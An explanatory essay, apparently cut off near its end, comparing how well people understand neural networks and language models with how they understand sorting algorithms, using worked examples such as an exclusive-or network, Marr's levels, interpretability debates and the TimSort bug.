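# Can we say how a neural network works? Sorting algorithms, CPUs and language models compared

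## What can anyone read off a neural network, and what is missing?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple arithmetic steps. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that produce text. A model's behavior depends on billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which an automatic procedure sets during training. Anyone with a copy of a model can print out every weight. They can also run the model on a sentence and record every intermediate number, or activation, that it computes on the way to the answer, which gives them better data than any neuroscientist has about a brain.

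Yet the companies that build these models report that they do not know how the models work. Anthropic's researchers write that "nobody really knows how they work internally" on the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its research on the insides of networks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that staff design the rules of training, but nobody designs the particular behaviours that emerge from it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 every frontier lab had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain fully the mechanisms inside a network, but Lindsey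 (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year it has turned towards work expected to benefit safety sooner.

Some researchers disagree. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. People who disagree this much about the same networks probably mean different things by "understanding" them.

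### A network small enough to see whole

The parts of a neural network are easy to define. A unit, or neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Units that work in parallel form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

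Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville work through a very small example in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, then two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The network has six weights and one nonzero constant. The four weights into the hidden units are all 1, and the two weights out of them are 1 and −2. There are only four possible inputs, so a complete record of the network's activity fits in a small table.

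| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is the exclusive-or of the inputs, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single weighted sum of the inputs cannot compute this function. As x₂ goes from 0 to 1, the output has to rise when x₁ is 0 and fall when x₁ is 1, and one fixed weight on x₂ cannot do both. The weighted sum with the least squared error gives 0.5 for every input. So the hidden units must contribute something, and it is reasonable to ask what.

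In this network, h₁ counts the ones, h₂ detects when there are two, and the output is the count, minus two in that case. This explanation would satisfy most people who ask how the network works. But it isn't in the table or the list of weights, and someone could recite every number in both without noticing that the network counts anything. The explanation also lets us predict cases outside the table. If h₂ only corrects the output for two ones, deleting it should leave a plain counter that outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four rows, and arithmetic confirms that it does.

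The table still allows more than one description of h₂. We could say that it detects two ones or that it measures how far the sum of the inputs exceeds one, and both descriptions fit all four rows. But if the inputs are 1 and 0.5, the activation of h₂ and the output are both 0.5. The second description predicts both numbers, while the first leaves it unclear what half a detection would be. An explanation can therefore fit every recorded activation and still be the poorer description of the arithmetic, though this matters only if the network will ever receive fractional inputs.

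### Where the weights come from

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville chose the weights in their example by hand. Real networks get theirs from training, which starts with random weights and a measure of error called the loss. For exclusive-or, the loss can be the squared difference between the actual and correct outputs, averaged over the four rows. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

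Suppose all the weights above are correct except the last, which is −1 instead of −2. The network still gets three rows right, but for the input (1, 1) it outputs 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, so the loss is ¼. The slope of the loss with respect to the faulty weight is twice the error times the activation of h₂, divided by the number of rows, which is 2 × 1 × 1 / 4 = ½. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.05, and the output for (1, 1) drops from 1 to 0.95. If the other weights stay fixed (in a real run they all move together), repeated steps bring the weight arbitrarily close to −2.

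This procedure uses errors and slopes, and nothing in it refers to counting or to there being two of anything. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville stress in *Deep Feedforward Networks* that the training examples specify what the output layer must produce but not what each hidden layer must do, which is why those layers are called "hidden". They also warn that gradient descent would usually not find whole-number weights as clean as these. Multiplying both weights into h₁ by 3.7 and dividing the weight out of it by 3.7 leaves every output unchanged. The loss is therefore the same, so training does not favour the whole-number weights, and a person reading the scaled weights would find it harder to spot the counter.

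### The same arithmetic in a language model

Most modern language models are transformers, which combine layers like the one above with a second kind of layer, called attention. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (usually pieces of words) and replaces each with an integer. The vocabulary of possible tokens usually has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries, according to *How LLMs Actually Work* (0xkato, 2026). The model then replaces each integer with a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding.

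*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, with hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and whatever the earlier layers have added.

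Attention layers move information between positions. Each has several attention heads working in parallel. For every token, a head computes a set of proportions over that token and the ones before it, mixes vectors derived from those tokens in those proportions, and adds the mixture to that token's stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. Like the exclusive-or network, but on a larger scale, they compute weighted sums, apply ReLU or a similar function, and compute weighted sums again. They typically have four times as many units as the residual stream has numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, with alternating attention and MLP blocks.

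After the last layer, a final set of weights, the unembedding, converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Training works as already described, but with much more text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes trillions of attempts to predict the next word, with a small adjustment to the weights after each. Chatbots then receive further training on examples of how a chatbot should answer.

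A transformer with no layers, a case Elhage and colleagues consider, is easy to explain. Its embedding goes straight to the unembedding, so it predicts the next token from the current token alone. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow which. For example, it can learn to give "Obama" a higher score after "Barack". No one has a comparably short explanation of a model with dozens of attention and MLP layers.

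A table of inputs and outputs would not help either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens each. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised this problem in a 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He pointed out that programmers who reverse engineer software without its source code cannot try every input either, so they work from the program, which is a finite description of what happens on all of them. Olah compares the weights of a network to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. A programmer learns almost nothing from the instruction y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, the −2 in the exclusive-or network is only a number until someone has worked out that the unit behind it marks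 a second 1. The analogy offers some hope, since people do manage to reverse engineer large programs. But it also implies that the activations must be divisible into parts with separate meanings, and Olah concedes that many individual neurons have no single meaning that anyone can find.

### Marr's cash register

David Marr's work on vision helps locate the gap. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, a chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*, he asked what it takes to understand a machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as his example.

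The most abstract level of explanation covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for them in two separate piles comes to the same total, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr notes that only addition meets these conditions. The second level covers how the machine represents numbers and what algorithm it uses to add them. Most registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost first and carry. The third level is the physical device that carries out the algorithm. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the transistors in the register, and Marr mentions a computer built from wooden Tinkertoys that could play tic-tac-toe by a standard method that never loses.

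| Level | Cash register | Exclusive-or network | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it computes, and why | Addition, since fair bills obey its rules | 1 when exactly one input is 1 | Probabilities for the next token, since training favoured good predictions |
| Representation and algorithm | Decimal digits; add from the right and carry | Count the ones; subtract two if there are two | Mostly unknown |
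| Parts | Gears or transistors | Six weights and a constant | Billions of weights, and their activations on each input |

The levels constrain one another only loosely, as exclusive-or again shows. A different network, with hidden units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and their sum as its output, gives the same four answers, so complete knowledge of the top row of the table would not tell anyone which of the two networks they had. But nothing in this network counts how many inputs are 1. One hidden unit responds when only the first input is 1, and the other when only the second is. Deleting the second unit here leaves a test for the input (1, 0), not a counter.

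The top row is even weaker for a language model. The shoppers' rules single out one operation, whereas the goal of predicting the next token only ranks possible models by how well they predict it. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, SE Gyges gives the example of a chatbot that writes a poem about bees on request. The request and the training data explain why there is a poem about bees, but not how the matrices produce it. Gyges therefore concludes that people understand the architecture, the training method and the objective, but mostly do not understand the trained result. Some critics hold that understanding the first three is enough.

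We could fill in the middle row by calling the vectors the representation and the full run of multiplications and additions the algorithm, but that would only copy the bottom row into the middle one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) rightly calls this a trivial use of Marr's scheme. By that standard, the list of six weights would already explain how the network computes exclusive-or.

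The middle row may have no tidy entry. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so explanations of them may have to cover both. Even the small network shows a hint of this, since "count the ones" is hardly more than x₁ + x₂ put into words. The same paper notes that some advocates of neural networks as models of human thought doubt whether much of human behaviour has a functional explanation.

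Researchers can test an explanation by, for example, predicting a property of the text from the activations or copying activations from one run into another, but they first need to know what the test would show. One sentence was enough to explain the exclusive-or network, yet it took a fractional input to show that a different sentence described the arithmetic better. What would the equivalent explanation be for a large language model, if it fits in a sentence or even a book, and how would anyone know it was right?

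## Does knowing how a network was built mean knowing how it works?

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), of Radboud University, argue that knowing how a network was built does mean knowing how it works. They compare the claim that nobody knows how neural networks work with mysterianism, the idea that nobody can understand the human mind, and write that taking this attitude to something people engineered is "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". They argue that people know a network's mechanistic structure because people designed and built it. People also know its purpose and the mathematical function it has to approximate, which takes each input to its target output. A contributor to the blog of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, had earlier described deep learning as a "number-crunching white box" that starts to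 look mysterious when people try and fail to force its results into familiar concepts.

The rest of the Radboud case deals with objections. Large networks consist of small units that experts understand. Nobody can predict everything a network will do, but the same is true of pendulums and databases. The data that the network has stored does remain unknown. "Understanding" has no technical meaning in these debates, where people use the word to make AI seem mysterious and so sell it.

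### Two networks from one design

The two exclusive-or networks described earlier are a fair test of the main claim because they have the same design, purpose and target, but only one of them counts.

Given the input (½, ½), the counting network computes ReLU(1) − 2 × ReLU(0) = 1, and the other computes ReLU(0) + ReLU(0) = 0. Someone who knew only the design, the purpose and the target would know everything on Guest and colleagues' list, but could not say which answer to expect. If we count the weights as part of the structure, anyone can calculate both answers, but then everyone who downloads a language model's weights would count as understanding it.

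The phrase "designed and built" fits Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, better than it fits a large language model. Deep Blue's engineers could have said what each number in it meant and roughly how changing one would affect its play, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI. Nobody can do this for a large language model, because nobody picked its numbers. Networks "aren't built; they're grown", as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a phrase now common in the field. Researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, so they leave the choice to training, Quanta Magazine reports.

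Calling neural networks "grown" exaggerates a little, because engineers do choose the architecture, and some facts about a trained model follow from that choice alone. The attention heads in a GPT-style transformer can only draw on the current token and earlier ones, so we know without inspecting the weights that the tenth word of a prompt cannot affect how the model processes the fifth. But the design leaves a vast number of possible networks open, and gradient descent determines which one results. Gyges points out how odd it is that AI researchers have to reverse engineer their own networks despite knowing exactly how they made them. People usually reverse engineer a product because its makers won't tell them how they made it.

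### One unit and many

In older networks, each unit does the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities. It takes the usual weighted sum z, including the bias, and returns 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) instead of ReLU(z), so the result is always between 0 and 1. Doctors use the same formula to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of heart disease from age and blood pressure. Guest and colleagues observe that experts understand logistic regression, and ask what is supposed to change when there are hundreds or thousands of such units.

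A single weighted sum cannot compute exclusive-or, and passing it through the logistic formula doesn't help, because the result still rises whenever the sum does. A network of only three logistic units, two of them hidden, can compute it.

The philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) adopts this definition for neural networks. Someone who understands one unit knows about the parts and operations but not how the weights organise them, which is the only difference between the two exclusive-or networks.

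Computer scientists who reject the step from one unit to many usually appeal to two more general results. One is universal approximation. Take any continuous function on a closed, bounded range, and any margin of error above zero. Some network with a single hidden layer stays within that margin over the whole range, as long as it can have as many units as it needs. With ReLU units it is easy to see why. The combination

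T(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

is a triangular bump: it climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays there. (The counting network for exclusive-or is this same bump applied to x₁ + x₂. It can do without the last term because its sum never exceeds 2.) A row of such bumps with different heights traces out a curve, and the narrower the bumps, the closer the fit.

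The other result is Turing completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of steps, so it can't run programs of unlimited length. But a chatbot takes its own output as input as it writes, and with that loop and no limit on the length of the text, a transformer can in principle run any program. The basic idea goes back to at least 1943, when, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that their very simple model neurons could perform all logical functions once connected together.

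Both results are evidence against the argument that we understand a network because we understand a single unit. If understanding one part were enough, anyone who understood a logic gate would understand every program a computer can run.

### What networks could compute and what training finds

It is tempting to draw a stronger conclusion, that networks must do more than statistics because they can run any algorithm. Neither theorem supports it. Consider a network with ten hidden units that approximates x² between 0 and 1:

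N(x) = 0.1 ReLU(x) + 0.2 [ReLU(x − 0.1) + ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + ReLU(x − 0.9)]

Its output is never more than 0.0025 away from the true square in that range. The network joins eleven points on the curve with straight lines instead of multiplying x by itself. Beyond the last point it extends the last line, so for x = 2 it returns 2.9 instead of 4. Someone who believes that neural networks only store data and fill in the gaps can still accept the universal approximation theorem, because one way to prove it is to build a network that does this.

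The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will reach them from a random start with a given set of examples. It is an open question how much of the space of possible algorithms training can reach.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. If training continues, its performance on new examples can suddenly improve, sometimes until it is nearly perfect. Researchers have also estimated the network's complexity during training, for instance by how long a description of it would have to be. The complexity rises while the network memorises and falls as it begins to generalise, which suggests that it has replaced a collection of examples with a simpler rule. These cases show that training sometimes produces more than a store of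 examples, but most of the clear ones involve small networks and simple tasks, so they don't show how much of a chatbot's skill comes from rules and how much from memory.

A network with two hidden units can compute exclusive-or, even though neither input is correlated with the output. When x₁ is 0, the output is 1 half the time, and the same is true when x₁ is 1. So Guest and colleagues are wrong, in the ordinary statistical sense of "correlation", to claim that neural networks, as "turbo-charged statistical models", can only provide correlations. "Correlation" can also mean any regularity in the data, including one that involves several inputs at once. But then every rule that fits the data is a correlation, and calling a network's output correlational doesn't specify which rule the network follows.

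### Is it only the data that nobody understands?

Guest and colleagues do accept that we don't know what data a model holds in compressed or stored form. They compare networks to databases. They argue that when a library digitises its documents and adds a search tool, the interesting thing to understand is what the documents contain, and that the same is true of a neural network. In their view, the amount of data is what has changed over the decades, growing from nine thousand data points in 1988 to ImageNet's 14 million images in 2018, and then to nearly everything on the internet by 2025.

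This argument has some force, since the chatbot mentioned earlier could hardly have written its poem about bees without the training data. Cybernetic Forests' *The Black Box Myth* takes a middle position, arguing that the data explains why models write the text they do and that only the precise mechanism is unknown.

A database keeps its records separate from its search program, which programmers wrote and can read without seeing the records. In a neural network, training sets both the weights that hold the information and the weights that retrieve it, and these are often the same weights, so there is no separate program to read. Suppose the search program in a chess database, unknown to its users, calculated two moves ahead for any position not in the records. The users could know every record and still misjudge what the system would output.

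Compression makes the difficulty worse for the data view, because compressing data requires some method. For example, a table of all sums of two whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries. One way to shrink it is to drop every second entry and estimate the missing ones from their neighbours. Another is to replace the table with a short program that adds. Both return the right sums for the table, but only the program is much use for 4,000 + 5,000. Saying that a network has compressed its training data therefore implies that it uses some algorithm but doesn't identify which one. Grokking also suggests that the data alone don't identify the algorithm, because the network's way of handling the training examples changes while the examples stay the same.

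Knowing how a chess engine chooses its moves can help an opponent beat it. Suppose that an engine examines every line of play exactly three moves deep. An opponent who knows this can prepare a trap that takes effect on the fourth move. If the engine instead relies entirely on memorised positions, the opponent does better to play unusual moves that lead to positions it has no record of. Both engines have the same goal, may run on the same computer, and can look equally good in ordinary games. Even an opponent who has the source code will want to search it for the depth, to know how far ahead to set the trap.

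Guest and colleagues are right that unpredictability by itself doesn't show ignorance. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, follows equations that fit on a page, and physicists reasonably say that they understand how it works. Yet its motion is chaotic, so the smallest error in measuring the starting position soon ruins the forecast. Neural networks don't have this measurement problem. Given the same weights, input and random choices, and arithmetic done in the same order, the program produces the same output every time.

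In a message titled *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, a reader on an Italian mailing list agreed that networks are comprehensible, since anyone who runs the formulas again gets the same result. The reader objected only that ordinary people and universities lack the computing power to reproduce the large ones. Searching a table of 14 million records takes a moment, whereas producing a large network's numbers takes billions of billions of operations. That difference is real, but more computing power would only let more people rerun the calculation. The companies that own the computers can already do that, and some of their researchers say they don't know how the models work.

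Statistical mechanics is a closer parallel than the pendulum. It explains how pressure and temperature arise from very many colliding particles, and people developed it long after they knew how single billiard balls collide. They learned something about gases from it, although the laws for each particle had not changed.

### Who gains from the mystery?

Guest and colleagues argue that saying we don't understand AI serves to sell it. They have reason to be suspicious, because a product that its own makers don't understand sounds powerful. People can also easily go from "nobody knows how it works" to "it may well be conscious", which doesn't follow. Cybernetic Forests accuses the industry of using its own ignorance as evidence that it is right, that people should fear AI, or that governments can't properly regulate it.

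Yet companies can also profit from saying that the mystery has been solved. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz addressed the "black box" problem, the worry that nobody can see the logic behind a model's conclusions, in a briefing to the US President and later in a statement to the UK Parliament. The firm said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. It did not name the advancements. If Anyone Builds It, the source of this account, is fiercely critical of the firm's position but quotes the people involved.

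Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told the US Senate the same thing, admitted when pressed that it was untrue. More than a dozen others had signed the statement, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI research, and the programmer John Carmack. Carmack later said he hadn't proofread it and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue".

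Andreessen Horowitz conceded that there had been a black box but said that new research had opened it. That is a factual claim about interpretability, and it is false. Its being false doesn't refute Guest and colleagues at Radboud, who say that there was never a black box. But the episode does weaken their account of why people talk about black boxes, because an investor in AI companies found it convenient to tell lawmakers who were considering rules for AI that the models were understood.

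Not everyone who admits ignorance about how these networks work sells chatbots. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, published in the journal *Daedalus*, Ganguli (2026) wrote that "we hardly understand how it works" and called for physicists, neuroscientists and AI researchers to build a new science together. Scientists who call for a new science may also want funding for it. Everyone in this debate has some interest in the answer, so it is better to look at what each side claims to know.

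Saying that nobody knows how a neural network works is different from saying that nobody can know. Only the second claim is mysterianism, which Guest and colleagues define as the idea that something cannot be understood. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted in If Anyone Builds It, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". But Gao also did early work on tools for understanding them, which suggests that Gao thought it was possible.

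### Four questions behind one phrase

Guest and colleagues are right that "understanding" is not a technical term here, and "mechanistic" is hardly better. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of it in research on neural networks. The narrowest technical use requires a claim about causes, a looser one covers any look inside a model, and another refers to a particular community of researchers. When Guest and colleagues say that people know a network's mechanistic structure, they mean the structure that engineers designed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability is more demanding, because it requires causal explanations of the trained network that evidence could prove wrong. People using these different definitions can therefore truthfully disagree about whether they have mechanistic knowledge of the same model.

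It helps to replace "how does it work?" with more specific questions.

| Question | What would answer it | What people know about large language models |
|---|---|---|
| How did people make it? | The architecture, the training method and the data | The developers know, though they often keep details secret |
| What is it for? | The training objective and the intended use | Known |
| Which algorithm does it run? | Its representations and steps, described well enough to predict new cases | Known in part, for a few behaviours |
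| Why did it give this output? | A full record of the arithmetic, or the few causes that made the difference | The record is available; the causes are usually unknown |

Nobody in this debate seriously disputes the first two rows. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes a 2023 statement by Anthropic's researchers, who said that they understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why that mathematics leads to the behaviour they see. Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear that people who answer "yes" are referring to the top of the table and people who answer "no" are referring to the bottom.

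Researchers can find out why a model gave a particular output even when they don't know the algorithm it uses. In 2024 many language models claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce investigated this mistake in a small model from Meta. According to If Anyone Builds It, they had collected the kinds of text that most strongly activated each position in the network and had another AI summarise them in English. Some of the positions most active during the mistake had responded to dates, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. They had found a cause of one error without working out how the model compares numbers when it gets them right. If Anyone Builds It also notes that a similar bug in a five-line program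 would have been trivial to fix.

The remaining disagreement is about the algorithm. Part of it is about words. People can choose whether to say they understand a network when they don't know its algorithm, provided that they don't use "we understand it" to suggest that someone can predict how a model will fail. The other part is about the networks themselves. If the contributor to Communications of the ACM is right that their results don't fit familiar concepts, there may be no account of a language model's algorithm that is much shorter than its weights. In that case, the engineers who know the design and can run the arithmetic may already know most of what anyone ever will. Interpretability researchers are betting that shorter accounts exist for at least some of what models do. Whether they exist depends on what training has put into the weights, so neither universal approximation nor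 a definition of "understanding" can settle the question.

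## What do we know when we understand a sorting algorithm?

A sorting algorithm puts a list of items in order, such as numbers from smallest to largest. Nobody disputes that programmers understand the common ones, so we can use them as a standard for judging claims about neural networks. Understanding a sorting algorithm involves knowing several things, and people can know some of them without the others.

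### What a sorting program has to do

A specification states exactly what a program must achieve, but not how. The usual specification of sorting has two conditions. The output must be in order, with no item larger than the next, and it must be a permutation of the input, with the same items each appearing as many times as before. Neither condition is enough alone, because a program that always returns an empty list meets the first, and a program that returns its input unchanged meets the second.

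A program can meet both conditions and still not do what people want. Suppose an office sorts its staff list by name and then by department. Most people would expect the names within each department to stay in alphabetical order. But the second sort treats everyone in a department as equal, so a program can shuffle them and still meet both conditions. Programmers call a sort stable if it keeps equal items in their original order. Merge sort is a fast method that sorts parts of a list separately and then merges them. Most formal proofs about it do not cover stability, according to *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024).

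### Why insertion sort works

Many people arrange a hand of cards by insertion sort. The algorithm takes the second item and moves it left if the first is larger. Then it takes the third item and moves it left past every larger one, and so on to the end of the list. For the list 5, 2, 4, 1 this takes three passes.

| Passes completed | Sorted part | Rest of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2, 4, 1 |
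| 1 | 2, 5 | 4, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | (empty) |

In every row, the sorted part contains the items that started in those places, now in order, and the program has not moved the rest. A statement like this, which is true before and after every pass of a loop, is called a loop invariant.

To prove that the invariant always holds, we start before the first pass, when the sorted part has one item and is therefore in order. Now suppose the invariant holds before some pass. The next item moves left past the larger items and stops at the first one that isn't larger, or at the start of the list. The items it passed are all larger, and any still to its left are no larger, because they were already in order and the nearest of them, the biggest, is no larger. So the sorted part is in order again, with one more item, and the program has only rearranged items without adding or losing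 any.

After n − 1 passes on a list of n items, the sorted part is the whole list, and both conditions of the specification hold. (A list with one item or none needs no passes.) The argument does not depend on the list's length or values, so these few sentences cover every list. They also show that insertion sort is stable, since an item stops when it meets its equal. If a programmer changed "larger" to "larger or equal", the output would still be in order, but equal items would come out reversed.

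Someone who knows how the program works can also predict how long it will take. Each step to the left corrects exactly one pair of items that were in the wrong order, so the number of steps equals the number of such pairs. The list 5, 2, 4, 1 has five such pairs. A list of 1,000 items that is already in order has none, and the program finishes after 999 comparisons. The same list reversed has 499,500 and needs that many comparisons. Someone who had only timed the program on nearly sorted lists would not expect the reversed list to take so much longer.

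We can also prove a minimum number of comparisons for any method that sorts by comparing items, including methods nobody has invented yet. A list of n different items can arrive in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the program has to rearrange each of them differently. A comparison of two items has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases. The method therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. Four items have 24 orders, and log₂ 24 is about 4.6, so no such method can sort every four-item list with four comparisons. For 1,000 items the minimum is 8,530. Merge sort never needs more than 8,977, so no other comparison method can do much better in the worst case.

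### When a few tests prove everything

Tests normally support a claim only about the inputs tested. A program might pass a million tests and still fail on every list of 1,001 items. But for one kind of sorting device, a small set of tests proves that it sorts every input correctly.

A comparator network has a fixed number of wires, each carrying one value. A comparator connects two wires, compares their values and puts the smaller one on the wire with the lower number. The network makes the same comparisons in the same places whatever the values are. This one has four wires and five comparators:

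(1,2) (3,4) (1,3) (2,4) (2,3)

According to the 0-1 principle, a comparator network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones also sorts every sequence of any other values. *Sorting networks*, an online tutorial that cites Donald Knuth's 1973 textbook for the principle, calls it indispensable for proving such networks correct. A network with four wires has only 16 possible inputs made of zeros and ones, and some of these become identical after the first two comparators.

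| Inputs | After (1,2) (3,4) | After (1,3) (2,4) | After (2,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 0001, 0010 | 0001 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0100, 1000 | 0100 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 1100 | 1100 | 0011 | 0011 |
| 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 | 0101 | 0101 | 0011 |
| 0111, 1011 | 0111 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 1101, 1110 | 1101 | 0111 | 0111 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |

All 16 possible inputs of four zeros and ones end with the zeros before the ones, so the network sorts any four values. It uses five comparisons, the fewest that can sort four items.

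Lecture notes from the University of Illinois derive the principle from a fact about functions that never reverse order, meaning that f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y. For any such function, the smaller of f(x) and f(y) is f applied to the smaller of x and y. Applying f before a comparator therefore gives the same result as applying it after, and the same is true for a whole network of comparators.

Suppose we remove the last comparator and feed in 1, 4, 2, 3. The output is 1, 3, 2, 4, with the 3 ahead of the 2. Let f turn every value up to 2 into 0 and every larger value into 1. The input becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and the output must become 0, 1, 0, 1, which is also unsorted. We can convert any mistake on ordinary values into a mistake on zeros and ones in this way. So if a network correctly sorts every input made of zeros and ones, it correctly sorts every other input too.

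Sixteen wires can carry 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different sequences of zeros and ones, while sixteen different values can be arranged in 16! ≈ 20.9 trillion orders. At a million tests a second, testing every sequence of zeros and ones takes less than a tenth of a second, and testing every order of the sixteen values takes about eight months.

The shortcut depends on knowing that the device is a comparator network. A program could instead count the zeros in its input, write that many zeros and fill the remaining places with ones. It would also pass all 65,536 tests, but it would turn the list 3, 2 into 1, 1. Nobody knows of a comparable principle for large language models, so good results on a finite set of prompts don't prove anything about the other 10⁵⁰ or so.

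### The bug in TimSort

*Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* (2019) notes that TimSort is the default sorting method in Java, Python and Android. TimSort looks for runs (stretches of the list that are already in order), records their lengths on a stack and merges neighbouring runs. Its designers relied on the invariant that each run on the stack is longer than the next two put together. If this holds, the lengths increase so fast towards the bottom of the stack that even an enormous list needs only a short stack. Java's programmers used this to decide how much space to reserve for the stack.

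After adding a new run, the program checked the invariant only near the top of the stack. Suppose the stack holds runs of 280, 190, 60 and 50 items, and the next run has 70. Since 60 is less than 50 + 70, the program merges the runs of 60 and 50, which leaves 280, 190, 110 and 70. Now 190 is more than 110 + 70, so the program stops checking. But 280 is less than 190 + 110, so the invariant has failed further down the stack.

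Stijn de Gouw and colleagues found the mistake in 2015, when they tried to prove the Java version correct. They built an input that needed more space than Java had reserved and crashed the program, as *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018) recounts. They then proved that a corrected version could not crash in this way, but *A bargain for mergesorts* points out that they did not prove that its output was in order or a permutation of the input. Java kept the faulty rule but reserved more space, enough for 49 runs. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* later presented an input that needed 50.

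TimSort's designers understood their algorithm by any ordinary standard, and the idea behind it was sound. But they were wrong about one claim, and years of everyday use had not exposed the error.

A proof holds only under its assumptions. The proof for insertion sort assumes that for any two items, at least one is less than or equal to the other. Most programming languages have a special value called NaN ("not a number") for results such as 0/0, and it is not less than, equal to or greater than any value. Insertion sort therefore leaves the list 3, NaN, 1 unchanged, with 3 ahead of 1, because 3 is not greater than NaN and NaN is not greater than 1. A proof may also treat a program's counters as ordinary whole numbers, when the real ones wrap round to a negative number once they pass a maximum. *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY* reports that Java's standard linked list did not handle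 this correctly.

### Sorting routines that nobody designed

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, an AI system that discovered new sorting routines by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. Google DeepMind (2023), which built AlphaDev, announced that the results surpassed algorithms that scientists and engineers had refined over decades. Some of the routines sort only three, four or five items, a task that programs for sorting longer lists perform repeatedly.

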